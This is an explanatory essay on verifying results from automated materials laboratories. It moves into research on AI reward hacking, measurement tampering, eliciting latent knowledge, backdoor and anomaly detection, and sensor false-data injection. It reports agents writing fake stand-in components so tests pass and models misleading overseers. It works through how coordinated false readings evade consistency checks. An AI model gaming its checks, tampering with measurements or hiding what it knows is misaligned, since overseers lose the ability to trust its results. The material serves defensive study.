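The team says that readers misunderstood its novelty claim, and that the targets were meant to be new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily to science. The corrected title refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". A table in the supplement now lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for all but four of the 42 compounds that the A-Lab or its staff made or may have made. The one-sentence summary in the PubMed Central copy still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

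The researchers also defend the laboratory's basic approach, arguing that the software was generally reliable at identifying the main compound in a sample, which is what it needed to improve a recipe. Active learning, the stage in which results guide the next recipes, raised the yield for nine targets, six of which had started at zero. The researchers acknowledge that many samples contained prominent by-products and suggest adding techniques such as electron microscopy in future laboratories.

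The correction resolves only part of the dispute. In each of the 36 confirmed cases, the team found a satisfactory fit only when the model included the target. But the team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success because, it argues, the calculations could not have represented disorder. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this argument because order affects properties such as magnetism and conductivity. The team therefore counts the mixed oxide with the composition Mg₃NiO₄ as a success, while Leeman and colleagues would count it as a failure.

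For another target, Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the disagreement affects the loop itself. Leeman and colleagues fitted its pattern with 44% barium tin oxide, 21% of a known compound with the target's composition but with tin and zirconium mixed at random, and leftover ingredients. The original paper had reported that the target made up more than half of the sample. If the critics are right, the A-Lab ended its search too early, even by the team's own definition of success. Ba₂ZrSnO₆ also appears as a product in the table of reactions that the A-Lab learned.

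For the A-Lab, the answers to Xu and colleagues' questions differ. The robots mostly carried out the software's instructions. Across 2,455 samples in a year and a half, about 3.9% of operations had mechanical or communication faults. The results clearly guided later experiments. The record did not support the original claim, and it supports the corrected one only if readers accept the broader definition of success. The re-analysis used the original diffraction data, so it could correct a bad fit but could not resolve an ambiguity in the pattern, which requires a second method based on different physics.

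### A program that lists rival explanations

The A-Lab's group has since moved from seeking a single best fit to searching for every plausible one. Its program Dara, which also did the refinement for GALAXI, starts with a list of known compounds that contain the right elements. It builds combinations from the list one compound at a time and runs a Rietveld refinement on each promising combination. By default, it stops adding compounds when another would improve the fit by less than 2%, or when the combination has five. It then reports all the combinations that fit well, grouping compounds whose diffraction patterns are too similar to distinguish.

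Fei and colleagues designed Dara to test the kind of alternative explanation that Leeman and colleagues had found missing. If a laboratory is trying to make a new mixed crystal, Dara also checks whether a simple mixture of known compounds would explain the pattern.

One of their samples contained lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen, and Dara found four explanations for it with Rwp between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four shared the same two main components. The third could be silicon dioxide, a cobalt oxide or silicate, a cobalt aluminium oxide, or a sodium cobalt oxide, and the evidence for each was mainly one peak near 36.5 degrees. These scores are far better than the usual 5% to 15%, but cobalt fluoresces under the X-rays and raises the background, which lowers Rwp. A program that reported only the best-scoring explanation would have left out the other three.

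Fei and colleagues tested Dara on 20 powders that they had mixed from known ingredients. With two-minute scans, Dara identified 18 correctly, and the widely used commercial program Jade identified 16. With eight-minute scans, Dara identified all 20 and Jade identified 18.

Products of real reactions were harder. Among 20 of these, a human expert accounted for every peak in 16 patterns, Dara in 15 and Jade in 7. The comparison probably makes Dara look somewhat closer to the expert than it is, because the expert had seen Dara's suggestions. An answer that explains every peak can also still be wrong. In Dara's one additional failure, a small peak from the main product hid the absence of a yttrium oxide peak, and Dara chose the wrong crystal form of that oxide.

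Dara has no information about how a sample was made, so it may suggest metallic lithium or sodium in a powder left in open air, where neither would survive. An expert would rule this out immediately. If the sample contains a compound missing from the databases, Dara returns either a poor fit or nothing. A list of rival explanations helps only if someone chooses among them, so an automated planner that just takes the top answer would lose most of the benefit.

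### Experts review every fit

The A-Lab's group published a much larger set of results in 2026. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,035 reactions, one for every pair of 46 common ingredients. The A-Lab carried out the reactions and scanned the products, and Dara analysed the patterns. Human experts then reviewed all 1,950 refinements and scored the quality of each from 1 to 3.

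A year earlier, Fei and colleagues had called human analysis of patterns impractical at this scale. Human review could still be practical if checking a proposed fit takes much less time than finding one. But a reviewer who starts from a plausible answer may be less likely to think of another. A laboratory could measure this effect by giving some patterns to experts who have not seen Dara's answer.

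The published record allows later checks because it includes the raw patterns, the refinements and the reviewers' scores, and marks which entries came from people and which from software. It also lists requested and actual conditions separately. A thermocouple recorded the furnace temperature about once a minute, so readers can compare the actual heating with the programmed heating. The balance recorded how much of each ingredient went in and how much powder came out. Samples that the robots could not handle after heating, such as those that had turned liquid or clay-like, remain in the data as physical failures. The A-Lab also stored the leftover powder in labelled vials so that another laboratory could measure it by a different method.

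### Agents that must look at the plot

Shin and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, try to automate the visual inspection as well. Their method, AgentBuild, produces a language-model agent that can run a refinement and examine the plotted result. A scientist first writes a rubric that describes a competent analysis. The agent has to identify the right compounds without adding false ones, keep the chemistry plausible, and state its uncertainty and the alternatives. It must also inspect the full plot and enlarged sections, and act on what it finds.

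A second language model scores the agent against the rubric, and a third rewrites the agent's instructions and tools to improve the scores. Neither the agent nor the third model can change the rubric. Scientists can read the rubric, argue about it and reuse it when a better language model comes out, which would be difficult if their judgment existed only in the weights of a trained network.

The team tried the method on one sample of a lithium-conducting ceramic, scanned for progressively longer times. The agent had to meet every criterion on the current scans before receiving the next one. It reached the four-hour scan, where it produced credible fits but failed the rubric's strict requirements for how to carry out the work. A score based on Rwp alone would probably not have revealed that failure.

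The test covers only one material, so it shows little about the unfamiliar mixtures that the A-Lab produces. The judge is also a language model, and it may miss the same features of a plot as the agent. Shin and colleagues leave for future work whether an agent could learn to satisfy the rubric without doing the analysis properly. Until someone tests this, a crystallographer should still check a sample of the plots, including some that the judge has passed.

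### How much laboratories delegate, and who confirms the results

Automated laboratories now work in many fields. Xu and colleagues cite, among other examples, a system that mapped a polymer's structures at a synchrotron, a powerful X-ray source, without direct human intervention. The robot scientist Eve screened libraries of chemical compounds, retested the promising ones and used the results to look for better compounds.

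Xu and colleagues compare 28 such systems, two of which consist only of software that proposes experiments. For each, they record whether the published account shows that its developers confirmed the results with a different physical test, by repeating the experiment, both, or neither. Repeating the experiment is the weaker check. It can expose a random fault, but the A-Lab could have scanned its Mg₃NiO₄ many times and misread every pattern in the same way.

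How much a laboratory delegates to software is a poor guide to the quality of its evidence. Xu and colleagues note that a laboratory following a fixed script can produce very strong evidence if it measures and validates its results carefully. At the A-Lab in 2023, for example, software chose the recipes, read the patterns and decided when to stop, and the team took more than two years to establish which results held up. For the Precursor Genome, people fixed the list of reactions in advance and experts reviewed every refinement, so the software made fewer decisions and the project left a record that others can check.

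## When an AI system gains by making readings look good

A program scored on reported successes gains from false ones as well as real ones. If it also chooses the experiments, its choices affect which mistakes occur and how often, and a capable enough system may begin to cause them.

### Honest error, selected error and tampering

Suppose a laboratory reports that a powder contains the target compound when it doesn't, because its software misread the measured pattern. This is an honest error if the software would have been just as likely to misread the pattern if the mistake lowered its score.

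A selected error occurs when the instrument's errors are the same, but a program searches many experiments for those that score well. Urania's detectors with resonances at exactly the test frequencies were a similar case.

In tampering, the system itself causes the false reading. Searching for actions that score well can be enough to lead a system to tamper. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers systems that choose actions by their predicted results. If people can't tell whether a predicted good result is real or comes from corrupted measurements, and corrupting the measurements is easier than succeeding, the search may favour corrupting them.

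Tampering is deliberate if the system internally represents the reading as false and acts on that. An overseer might be able to extract that information about the fault, whereas a system that found a high-scoring error by chance may have none to extract.

### A thousand recipes, ten successes

Selected error can do a great deal of damage without any tampering. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 recipes, of which 10 truly make the target compound. An automated test recognizes 95% of the successes and wrongly passes 3% of the failures. On average it will report

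10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real successes

990 × 0.03 = 29.7 false ones.

Only about a quarter of the 39 reported successes are real, although the test classifies 97% of the recipes correctly. Most are false because recipes that fail outnumber those that work by 99 to 1. If 300 of the 1,000 recipes worked, the same test would report 285 real successes and 21 false ones, so 93% of the reported successes would be real. A test that worked well on familiar chemistry can therefore be badly misleading in a search for something new, where most attempts fail.

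The risk of a false pass grows when laboratories keep trying recipes for a target until one passes, as some, like the A-Lab, do. If the target can't be made and each attempt has an independent 3% chance of a false pass, ten attempts give a 26% chance of at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Because the search stops at the first pass, a false pass isn't rechecked, although a missed success is followed by another attempt.

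Ranking by score has a similar effect. If 1,000 samples all contain 50% of the target and the instrument has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest reading will be about 66%. A second scan of that sample would probably read close to 50%. Repeated scans would not, however, expose an error that occurs in every scan.

If a planner learns from its results, such recurring errors can come to make up most of its output. Suppose that 100 of the 990 failures contain a by-product whose peaks resemble the target's, and that the test passes 21 of them. It passes only 9 of the other 890, so the total number of false passes is still about 30. The pass rate is 21% for recipes that make the by-product and about 2% for all the others, including the ten that really work. If the planner takes its next 1,000 recipes from the group with the higher pass rate, about 210 will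 pass the test, but none of them will really work.

The 3% error rate was an average over recipes that the planner had not yet learned to favour. It stopped being a useful guide once the planner changed what it made, even though the test stayed the same and nobody intended to deceive anyone. An overseer should therefore measure the error rate on a random sample of what the planner is making now, and repeat this as the planner learns.

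### Agents that pass the test without doing the task

AI safety researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where the score often depends on automated tests.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) examines AI agents that set up software projects. When a required component was missing, some agents wrote a stand-in, and the tests passed only because of it. Telling the agents not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small. The paper also reviews EvilGenie, a benchmark in which reward hacking was more common in ambiguous tasks whose checks were defective or expected the wrong answer.

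Agents that carry out research have more opportunity to make readings look good. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studies agents whose score comes from a checking program that they can read and modify. Their hacks are often programs with several steps, so a reviewer who looks at one step at a time could easily miss them. Because such behaviour is difficult to measure, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known opportunities to cheat into test environments, so that a monitor can determine with certainty whether an agent has taken one. An overseer in a laboratory has no list of known opportunities to check.

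*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites 2026 accounts by OpenAI, and by the evaluator METR with Redwood Research, of models that broke out of their test environments and misled their overseers.

All of this evidence comes from software. A brief search of preprints found no documented case of tampering in a physical laboratory, which is only weak evidence that none has occurred. But much of a modern measurement chain is also software. If an agent is asked to get an instrument running and the driver is missing, it could write a stand-in that returns plausible numbers. The setup tests would then pass, but invented data would enter the record.

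### The diamond in the vault

A system that plans to fool a camera must somehow work out that the camera will be fooled. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how people could get that information from the system, and illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault.

An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and devices to stop thieves. Its core is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of these may stop the robber, while another lets the robber take the diamond and leaves a fake in its place. If the footage looks the same, people will rate both equally well. Yet to predict the footage correctly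 in the second case, the predictor presumably had to work out that the diamond would be gone.

One obvious remedy is to add a second output, called the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple scenarios where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

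Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator reports the predictor's account of the world in human terms. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. In every training scenario, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ when a fake is good enough to fool people, which is when the overseer most needs the truth.

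If people mislabel 50 of the 10,000 scenarios in the training data, the direct translator will match 9,950 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator will match all 10,000. Training would then favour the reporter that repeats people's mistakes.

A laboratory could have the same problem with a model that predicts diffraction patterns. The overseer wants to know whether the sample will contain the target compound, but a reporter trained on crystallographers' verdicts may have learned to predict whether a crystallographer would think so.

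Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works even in the worst case. One researcher proposes a way to train the reporter, another describes a possible predictor for which it fails, and they start again. To keep the argument manageable, they often assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. Real neural networks are much messier, so a method that fails in this setting may still work in practice, but they argue that a method that fails with a simple, plausible predictor is unlikely to be reliable with a messy one. They favour having many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might make them all give false readings.

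They also hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. In October 2026, Finke and colleagues still called the problem a key one in AI safety.

### Redwood Research's benchmark

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues ran the first experiments on this form of the problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four sets of text examples. Each example describes some actions and includes several yes-or-no measurements of whether an outcome occurred.

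| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python list still contains a "diamond" after a protector's and a robber's code has run | The highest shine and hardness in the list, and its printed description |
| Generated stories | An AI system in a story reaches its profit target | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines transactions |
| Text properties | A passage meets the last condition in a list | Three features that a rewritten passage should have if it does |
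| Function correctness | A short program does what its description asks | The program's results on test cases |

Each dataset has a trusted set of simple examples in which the measurements always match the outcome. For function correctness, these are programs of at most four lines. The untrusted set is broader and harder. It includes examples where every measurement is positive, which are real positives if the outcome occurred and fake positives if it did not. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, a rock of the same hardness remains, and other code alters the shine and the description.

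Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the measurements, including the false ones. They then tried to turn each model into a detector of fake positives without showing it the true outcomes in the untrusted set. They scored the detectors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

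The most successful method uses the contradictions that failed tampering may leave, such as a vault that passes the hardness test but not the shine test. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to distinguish examples with contradictory measurements from trusted ones. They then applied it to examples in which all the measurements agreed. On the diamond set, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93.

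Another probe learned to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes would look less like the trusted examples than real positives do. The probe scored 0.91.

**Leaving out the suspect examples.** In exclusion fine-tuning, the model learns to predict individual measurements from all the data, but learns its overall verdict without the untrusted examples in which every measurement was positive. This is meant to make the verdict depend on the diamond rather than on signs of tampering. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89, but Roger and colleagues doubt that it worked for the intended reason, because a simpler version scored 0.90.

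The paper is inconsistent about how these results compare with those of a probe trained on the true outcomes. It describes four methods as coming close to the probe on the diamond set in one passage, and none in another.

The methods did less well on the other datasets. The contradiction probe did best on the stories, where exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. The probe also beat the simple baselines on text properties, but no method beat them on function correctness. The models predicted the measurements themselves less accurately in these last two datasets, so they may have had less knowledge to extract. Failed tampering also left no strong evidence in those two datasets.

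Even with an AUROC of 0.93, a threshold that catches nearly all fake positives can also reject many real ones. Roger and colleagues set a threshold for the contradiction probe that let through 3.8% of the fake positives on the diamond set. If the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, that threshold would also reject about 38% of the real ones. A laboratory could accept this if the probe only decided which samples people should measure again, but not if it decided which results to discard.

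The contradiction probe failed in one variant of the stories, where the text stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned to predict what the auditor would find rather than whether tampering had occurred, which would make it a very simple form of the human simulator.

The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and no system was trying to evade detection. The researchers generated the examples of tampering from templates and prompts. In a powder laboratory, the trusted set could be samples that people mixed themselves, and the contradiction could be a conflict between the diffraction pattern and an elemental analysis.

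Later work has reduced the information a detector needs. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train several classifiers that all fit the trusted examples. On new, unlabelled examples, their method pushes the classifiers to disagree more confidently where they already disagree most. One classifier may then track the diamond while another tracks the readings. Daniels and colleagues describe the method's results on Redwood's benchmark as competitive, even though it did not use the untrusted measurements.

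Someone still has to pick the right classifier, which takes a few examples with known outcomes from the new conditions. The method also needs an estimate of the minimum rate at which the competing interpretations differ, and it performs poorly if the true rate is lower. If tampering is rare, that estimate will be hard to get right.

### Detecting an unusual reason

An overseer may be able to detect tampering without making the model explain it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes asking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Normally, the image stays the same from one frame of video to the next because the same atoms stay in place. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. A detector would only have to notice that the normal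 explanation no longer applies.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which a model behaves reasonably, but through unusual internal mechanisms. "Mechanism" and "explanation" are hard to define. The Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition when it made the proposal, and warned that finding explanations for a large model's behaviour might be impossible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies a related gap in current tools, which can show which learned features are active in a network but not which mechanisms are.

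Researchers have therefore relied on statistical signs that a model is working differently. The research group EleutherAI trained models to answer accurately when a question came from "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule when it came from "Bob". A simple detector distinguished the two modes with an average AUROC of 0.95. But the detector could have been responding to the name, since every normal question came from Alice.

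Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 names for each mode. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with other names. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. The best one averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on another, even with access to the unlabelled test questions. On the second model's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were below 0.8 and often close to chance.

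A newer method has produced much better results on a different test. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and observe how its performance changes on different inputs. If two inputs depend on the same internal machinery, the same changes should affect both. The basic score for a new input x is

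score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)],

where corr is the correlation across the altered weights w, and ℓ measures how badly the altered model predicts a given output. For x, that output is the one the original model actually gave. A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for the model's behaviour on x.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden rules that change a model's behaviour when the input contains a trigger. One model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The new method detected this backdoor with an AUROC of 0.98, while four methods that examine the model's internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. The new method also scored 1.00 on a model trained to make its internal activity look normal, though that training did not target the new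 method.

These results may not carry over to a laboratory. A backdoor is an artificial rule that researchers build into a model, and nobody knows whether a model that learned to fool a sensor would do so through an equally distinct mechanism. The method also weakens when the unusual behaviour is rare in training. On image models, its effectiveness rating fell from 0.93 to 0.63 when the share of training images with the trigger dropped from 5% to 0.1%, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit. It needs more computing than rival methods, and it requires trusted examples in which both the answer and the reason behind it are normal.

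### Models that hide what they know

If a system has a reason to mislead its overseers, it may also withhold what it knows when they ask. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The adapted test looks for the same kind of recognition in a model's internal states.

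Dingeto instructed eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The test picked out the correct option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models could not answer and 0.25 by chance. It can therefore help distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that doesn't have it.

Dingeto notes that a model trained to disguise its recognition can defeat the test. The multiple-choice questions also had answers that people already knew, unlike a question about a new sample. Finke and colleagues add that success on earlier test models proves little about more capable systems, because those models' secrets were too easy to extract.

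For now, such detectors are best suited to choosing which readings people should check. They can be a weak substitute for independent measurement, because overseers need independently verified cases to test them. If evidence for those cases comes only from sensors that the system can influence, the detector may learn to treat successful tampering as normal. One way to get better evidence is to use a held-out sensor, whose readings are not used to train the system or choose its actions.

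## How many independent measurements are enough

Christiano and colleagues feared that a sophisticated enough plan could fool even many independent sensors. For simple instruments, engineers have worked out exactly when that can happen. Much of the theory comes from work on electricity grids, where attackers may alter meter readings. The same algebra applies in a laboratory, where the attacker could be the AI system that runs the instruments.

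### False readings that fit together

Suppose a laboratory has two samples of powder, which weigh x₁ = 10 grams and x₂ = 4 grams. One scale weighs the first sample, another weighs the second, a third weighs both together, and a two-pan balance shows the difference. The readings should be 10, 4, 14 and 6. Engineers write such a set of readings as

z = Hx + noise,

where z lists the readings, x lists the unknown weights, and H is a table of numbers that states how much each unknown contributes to each reading. The row of H for the balance, for example, is (1, −1).

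With four readings and two unknowns, software can check the readings against one another. It finds the weights that best fit all four and raises an alarm if the readings differ from that fit by more than ordinary noise would explain. If only the first scale is wrong and shows 11, the least-squares weights are 10.33 and 4 grams, and three of the four readings don't match them.

An attacker can avoid the alarm by changing several readings together.

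| Instrument | Honest readings | False readings, first sample 1 g too heavy | False readings, second sample 1 g too heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale for x₁ | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Scale for x₂ | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Scale for x₁ + x₂ | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Balance for x₁ − x₂ | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Readings of 11, 4, 15 and 7 are false but fit perfectly, because untampered instruments would show them if the first sample weighed 11 grams. In general, the attacker chooses a false change c to the unknowns and adds Hc to the readings. Because Hx + Hc = H(x + c), the altered readings fit the false weights exactly as well as the original readings fitted the true ones, so the residual stays the same. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites an experiment in which such an attack biased the estimates of a state-of-the-art grid control system by more than 50% without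 setting off the alarm.

### Which readings to protect

Grid operators can use guards, cameras or tamper-proof communication to prevent an attacker from altering some meters' readings. They can choose which meters to protect using a theorem that Bi and Zhang credit to earlier work. Hidden errors of the form Hc are impossible if and only if the protected readings alone determine every unknown.

A hidden error c must leave the protected readings unchanged, so the false weights x + c must produce the same protected readings as the true weights x. If those readings determine the weights, x + c must equal x, and there is no error. If they don't, at least two different sets of weights produce the same protected readings, and the attacker can adjust the other readings to match the wrong set.

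Protecting only the first sample's scale therefore lets the attacker falsify the second weight, as in the last column of the table, and adding another protected scale for the first sample doesn't help. Protecting the scales for both samples prevents this. So does protecting the combined scale and the balance, because the sum and difference of the two weights determine both. In the powder laboratory, a second diffraction scan is like a second scale for the first sample.

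The theorem also means that if an attacker can change every unprotected reading, no number of them can replace a protected one. Once the protected readings determine everything, an overseer could calculate the result from them alone. The other readings then help reduce noise and show whether someone has interfered. Noise in the protected readings still leaves some room for deception. If a protected scale is accurate only to half a gram, an attacker can hide an error of about that size.

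Stopping every hidden attack requires protecting at least as many readings as there are unknowns. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2018) works through a standard test grid with 17 power readings and 13 unknowns, where 13 readings had to be protected. The smallest hidden attack changed only two readings, and protecting three was enough to stop all attacks that small. In the weighing example, every hidden error changes at least three readings, so an attacker who can reach only two will set off the alarm even if none are protected.

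Overseers can also save effort by protecting only the unknowns that matter. Bi and Zhang prove that a chosen unknown is safe from hidden errors if and only if the protected readings determine it. A laboratory that needs to know only how much of the target compound it made could therefore leave the exact amounts of the by-products unprotected. But a protected reading of x₁ + x₂ alone makes neither weight safe, because an attacker can raise one and lower the other by the same amount.

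### When nobody knows which sensors are corrupt

Sometimes an overseer can't be sure that any particular sensor is safe, but can assume that an attacker controls only a few. If N interchangeable sensors measure the same thing and up to M may be corrupt, the overseer can be certain of recovering the truth only if N is greater than 2M. With five furnace thermometers and at most two corrupt, at least three will agree on the true temperature and outnumber the rest. With four thermometers and two corrupt, the readings could be 900, 900, 1,000 and 1,000 degrees, and the overseer couldn't tell which pair was right. But as long as one sensor is uncorrupted, any false readings from the others will contradict it, so the overseer will still know that something is wrong.

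When the sensors measure different things, a more general rule applies. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) state in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* that an overseer can correct for s corrupt sensors if and only if removing any 2s sensors still leaves enough to determine every unknown. The factor of two arises because two rival explanations of the readings may each imply that a different set of s sensors is corrupt. The overseer can then use only the sensors outside both sets to decide between the explanations.

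Any two of the four weighing instruments determine both weights, so the overseer can correct one corrupt reading but not two. Suppose an attacker changes the first scale's reading to 11 and the combined scale's to 15, so that the four readings are 11, 4, 15 and 6. The false weights of 11 and 4 grams fit three of these readings, while the true weights fit only two. An overseer who trusted the majority would wrongly reject the balance's reading.

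Even when the readings contain enough information, finding the corrupt sensors can take too long. Mao and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. If 20 of 100 sensors are corrupt, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible combinations of corrupt sensors. If s sensors are corrupt, faster methods exist for some systems, including those in which at least 2s + 1 sensors can observe each independent part of the system's behaviour.

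Many laboratory instruments are nonlinear. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (Chong, Sandberg and Hespanha, 2020) gives two conditions that are together sufficient for them. N must again exceed 2M, and every group of N − 2M sensors must support an estimate whose error stays in proportion to any attack on that group.

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025) recovers a system's true state in some cases where more than half of the sensors are corrupted. In one simulation, an attacker controls four of the six sensors on a system with four unknowns. The method calculates the unknowns separately from each sensor, using readings from four successive moments. The two uncorrupted sensors give the same answer and the other four each give a different one, so the method picks the answer that occurs twice.

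This depends on several extra conditions. The overseer must know exactly how the system changes from one moment to the next, and the same sensors must stay corrupt throughout. A few sensors, or just one in this simulation, must be enough to determine every unknown over time. Liu's model also has no measurement noise. Most importantly, the attacker must not make the corrupt sensors agree. The false signals in the simulation were unrelated. If all four corrupt sensors had matched the same false state, they would have outvoted the two uncorrupted ones.

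Liu argues that such coordination is very hard, because the attacker must know the system's equations and solve for the right signals. Mao and colleagues assume an attacker who already knows everything about the system, which is the safer assumption if an AI system designed the instrument. Liu offers one guarantee that holds whatever the attacker does, but it never applies once half the sensors are corrupt, because the corrupt sensors can then form at least as many matching groups as the honest ones.

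### Interfering with the sample

An attacker can also leave the sensors alone and change what they measure. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) studies payments to landowners for carbon stored in soil. Programs estimate the carbon from the light the soil reflects, and most give a higher estimate when the soil is dry. A landowner who dries the soil before the measurement may be paid for carbon that isn't there, even though every sensor works correctly.

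In their model, sensor i reads

θ + αᵢs + noise,

where θ is the true value, s is the strength of the manipulation, and αᵢ is the sensor's sensitivity to it. If two sensors both have a sensitivity of 1 and both read 7, the true value could be 7 with no manipulation or 5 with a manipulation of 2. More sensors of the same kind would also read 7.

Sensors with different sensitivities reveal the manipulation. If α is 1 for one sensor and 0.2 for the other, and they read 7 and 5.4, then

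θ + s = 7

θ + 0.2s = 5.4.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.8s = 1.6, so s = 2 and θ = 5. A simple average of the readings would have given θ = 6.2. The manipulation is one more unknown that the readings have to determine. Each further kind of manipulation adds another, so two kinds require at least three sensors with suitably different sensitivities.

The sensitivities have to differ substantially because noise can swamp a small difference. If the second reading in the example is 0.4 too high, the estimate of θ rises from 5 to 5.5. If the sensitivities were 1 and 0.9, the same error would raise it from 5 to 9.

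Song and colleagues tested the idea with eight machine-learning models trained on 37,280 European soil samples. The models' sensitivities to a simulated change in moisture ranged from 0.004 to 1, relative to the most sensitive model. In simulations with the strongest manipulation, the usual ways of combining the readings overestimated the carbon by 31% to 57% on average, while solving for θ and s together underestimated it by 1.3% on average.

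That protection reduces accuracy when no one manipulates the measurements. In that case, the joint method missed the true value by 57% on average, against 24% for the best weighted average. It also detected an individual manipulation as large as the typical carbon content only 29% of the time, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Random errors may cancel over many plots of land, but the method is much less useful to a laboratory that needs the right answer for one sample.

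The model with a sensitivity of 0.004 also hardly responded to carbon, and explained only about 8% of the variation between samples. A sensor can therefore be immune to manipulation because it measures almost nothing. All eight models used the same spectrum, so a faulty spectrometer could cause errors in all of them. The method assumes that the overseer knows the sensitivities and which kind of manipulation to expect. An attacker who can shift individual reports at will can defeat it.

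### Shared causes of failure

All these results count sensors, and the counts are useful only if the sensors don't fail together. Suppose two channels each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000 measurements. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as a power cut or an error in a shared database. The probability of joint failure is then

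0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108,

or about once in 925 measurements. That is about 11 times as often as under independence, although nine failures in ten are still unrelated.

A third channel hardly helps if the same cause affects it too. The joint failure rate falls only from 0.108% to 0.100%, whereas three independent channels would all fail once in a million measurements. The shared cause sets a lower limit on the rate, however many such channels are added. GALAXI has such a limit because its networks and refinement program share a crystal database.

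When the failures have no single obvious cause, an overseer can use the correlation ρ between them, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 if two equally reliable channels always fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability of joint failure as

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The example above corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Correlation matters most when failures are rare, because p₁p₂ is then tiny and the second term makes up nearly the whole sum.

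### Different AI models make the same mistakes

A laboratory might ask a second AI model to check the first one's reading of a pattern. In most published tests, models from different companies make related mistakes, which weakens this check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

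Voting among such models can be less accurate than relying on one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't show which one.

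Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes such a panel is worth. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Nine models from seven families, with an average correlation of 0.391, count as 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation can't raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

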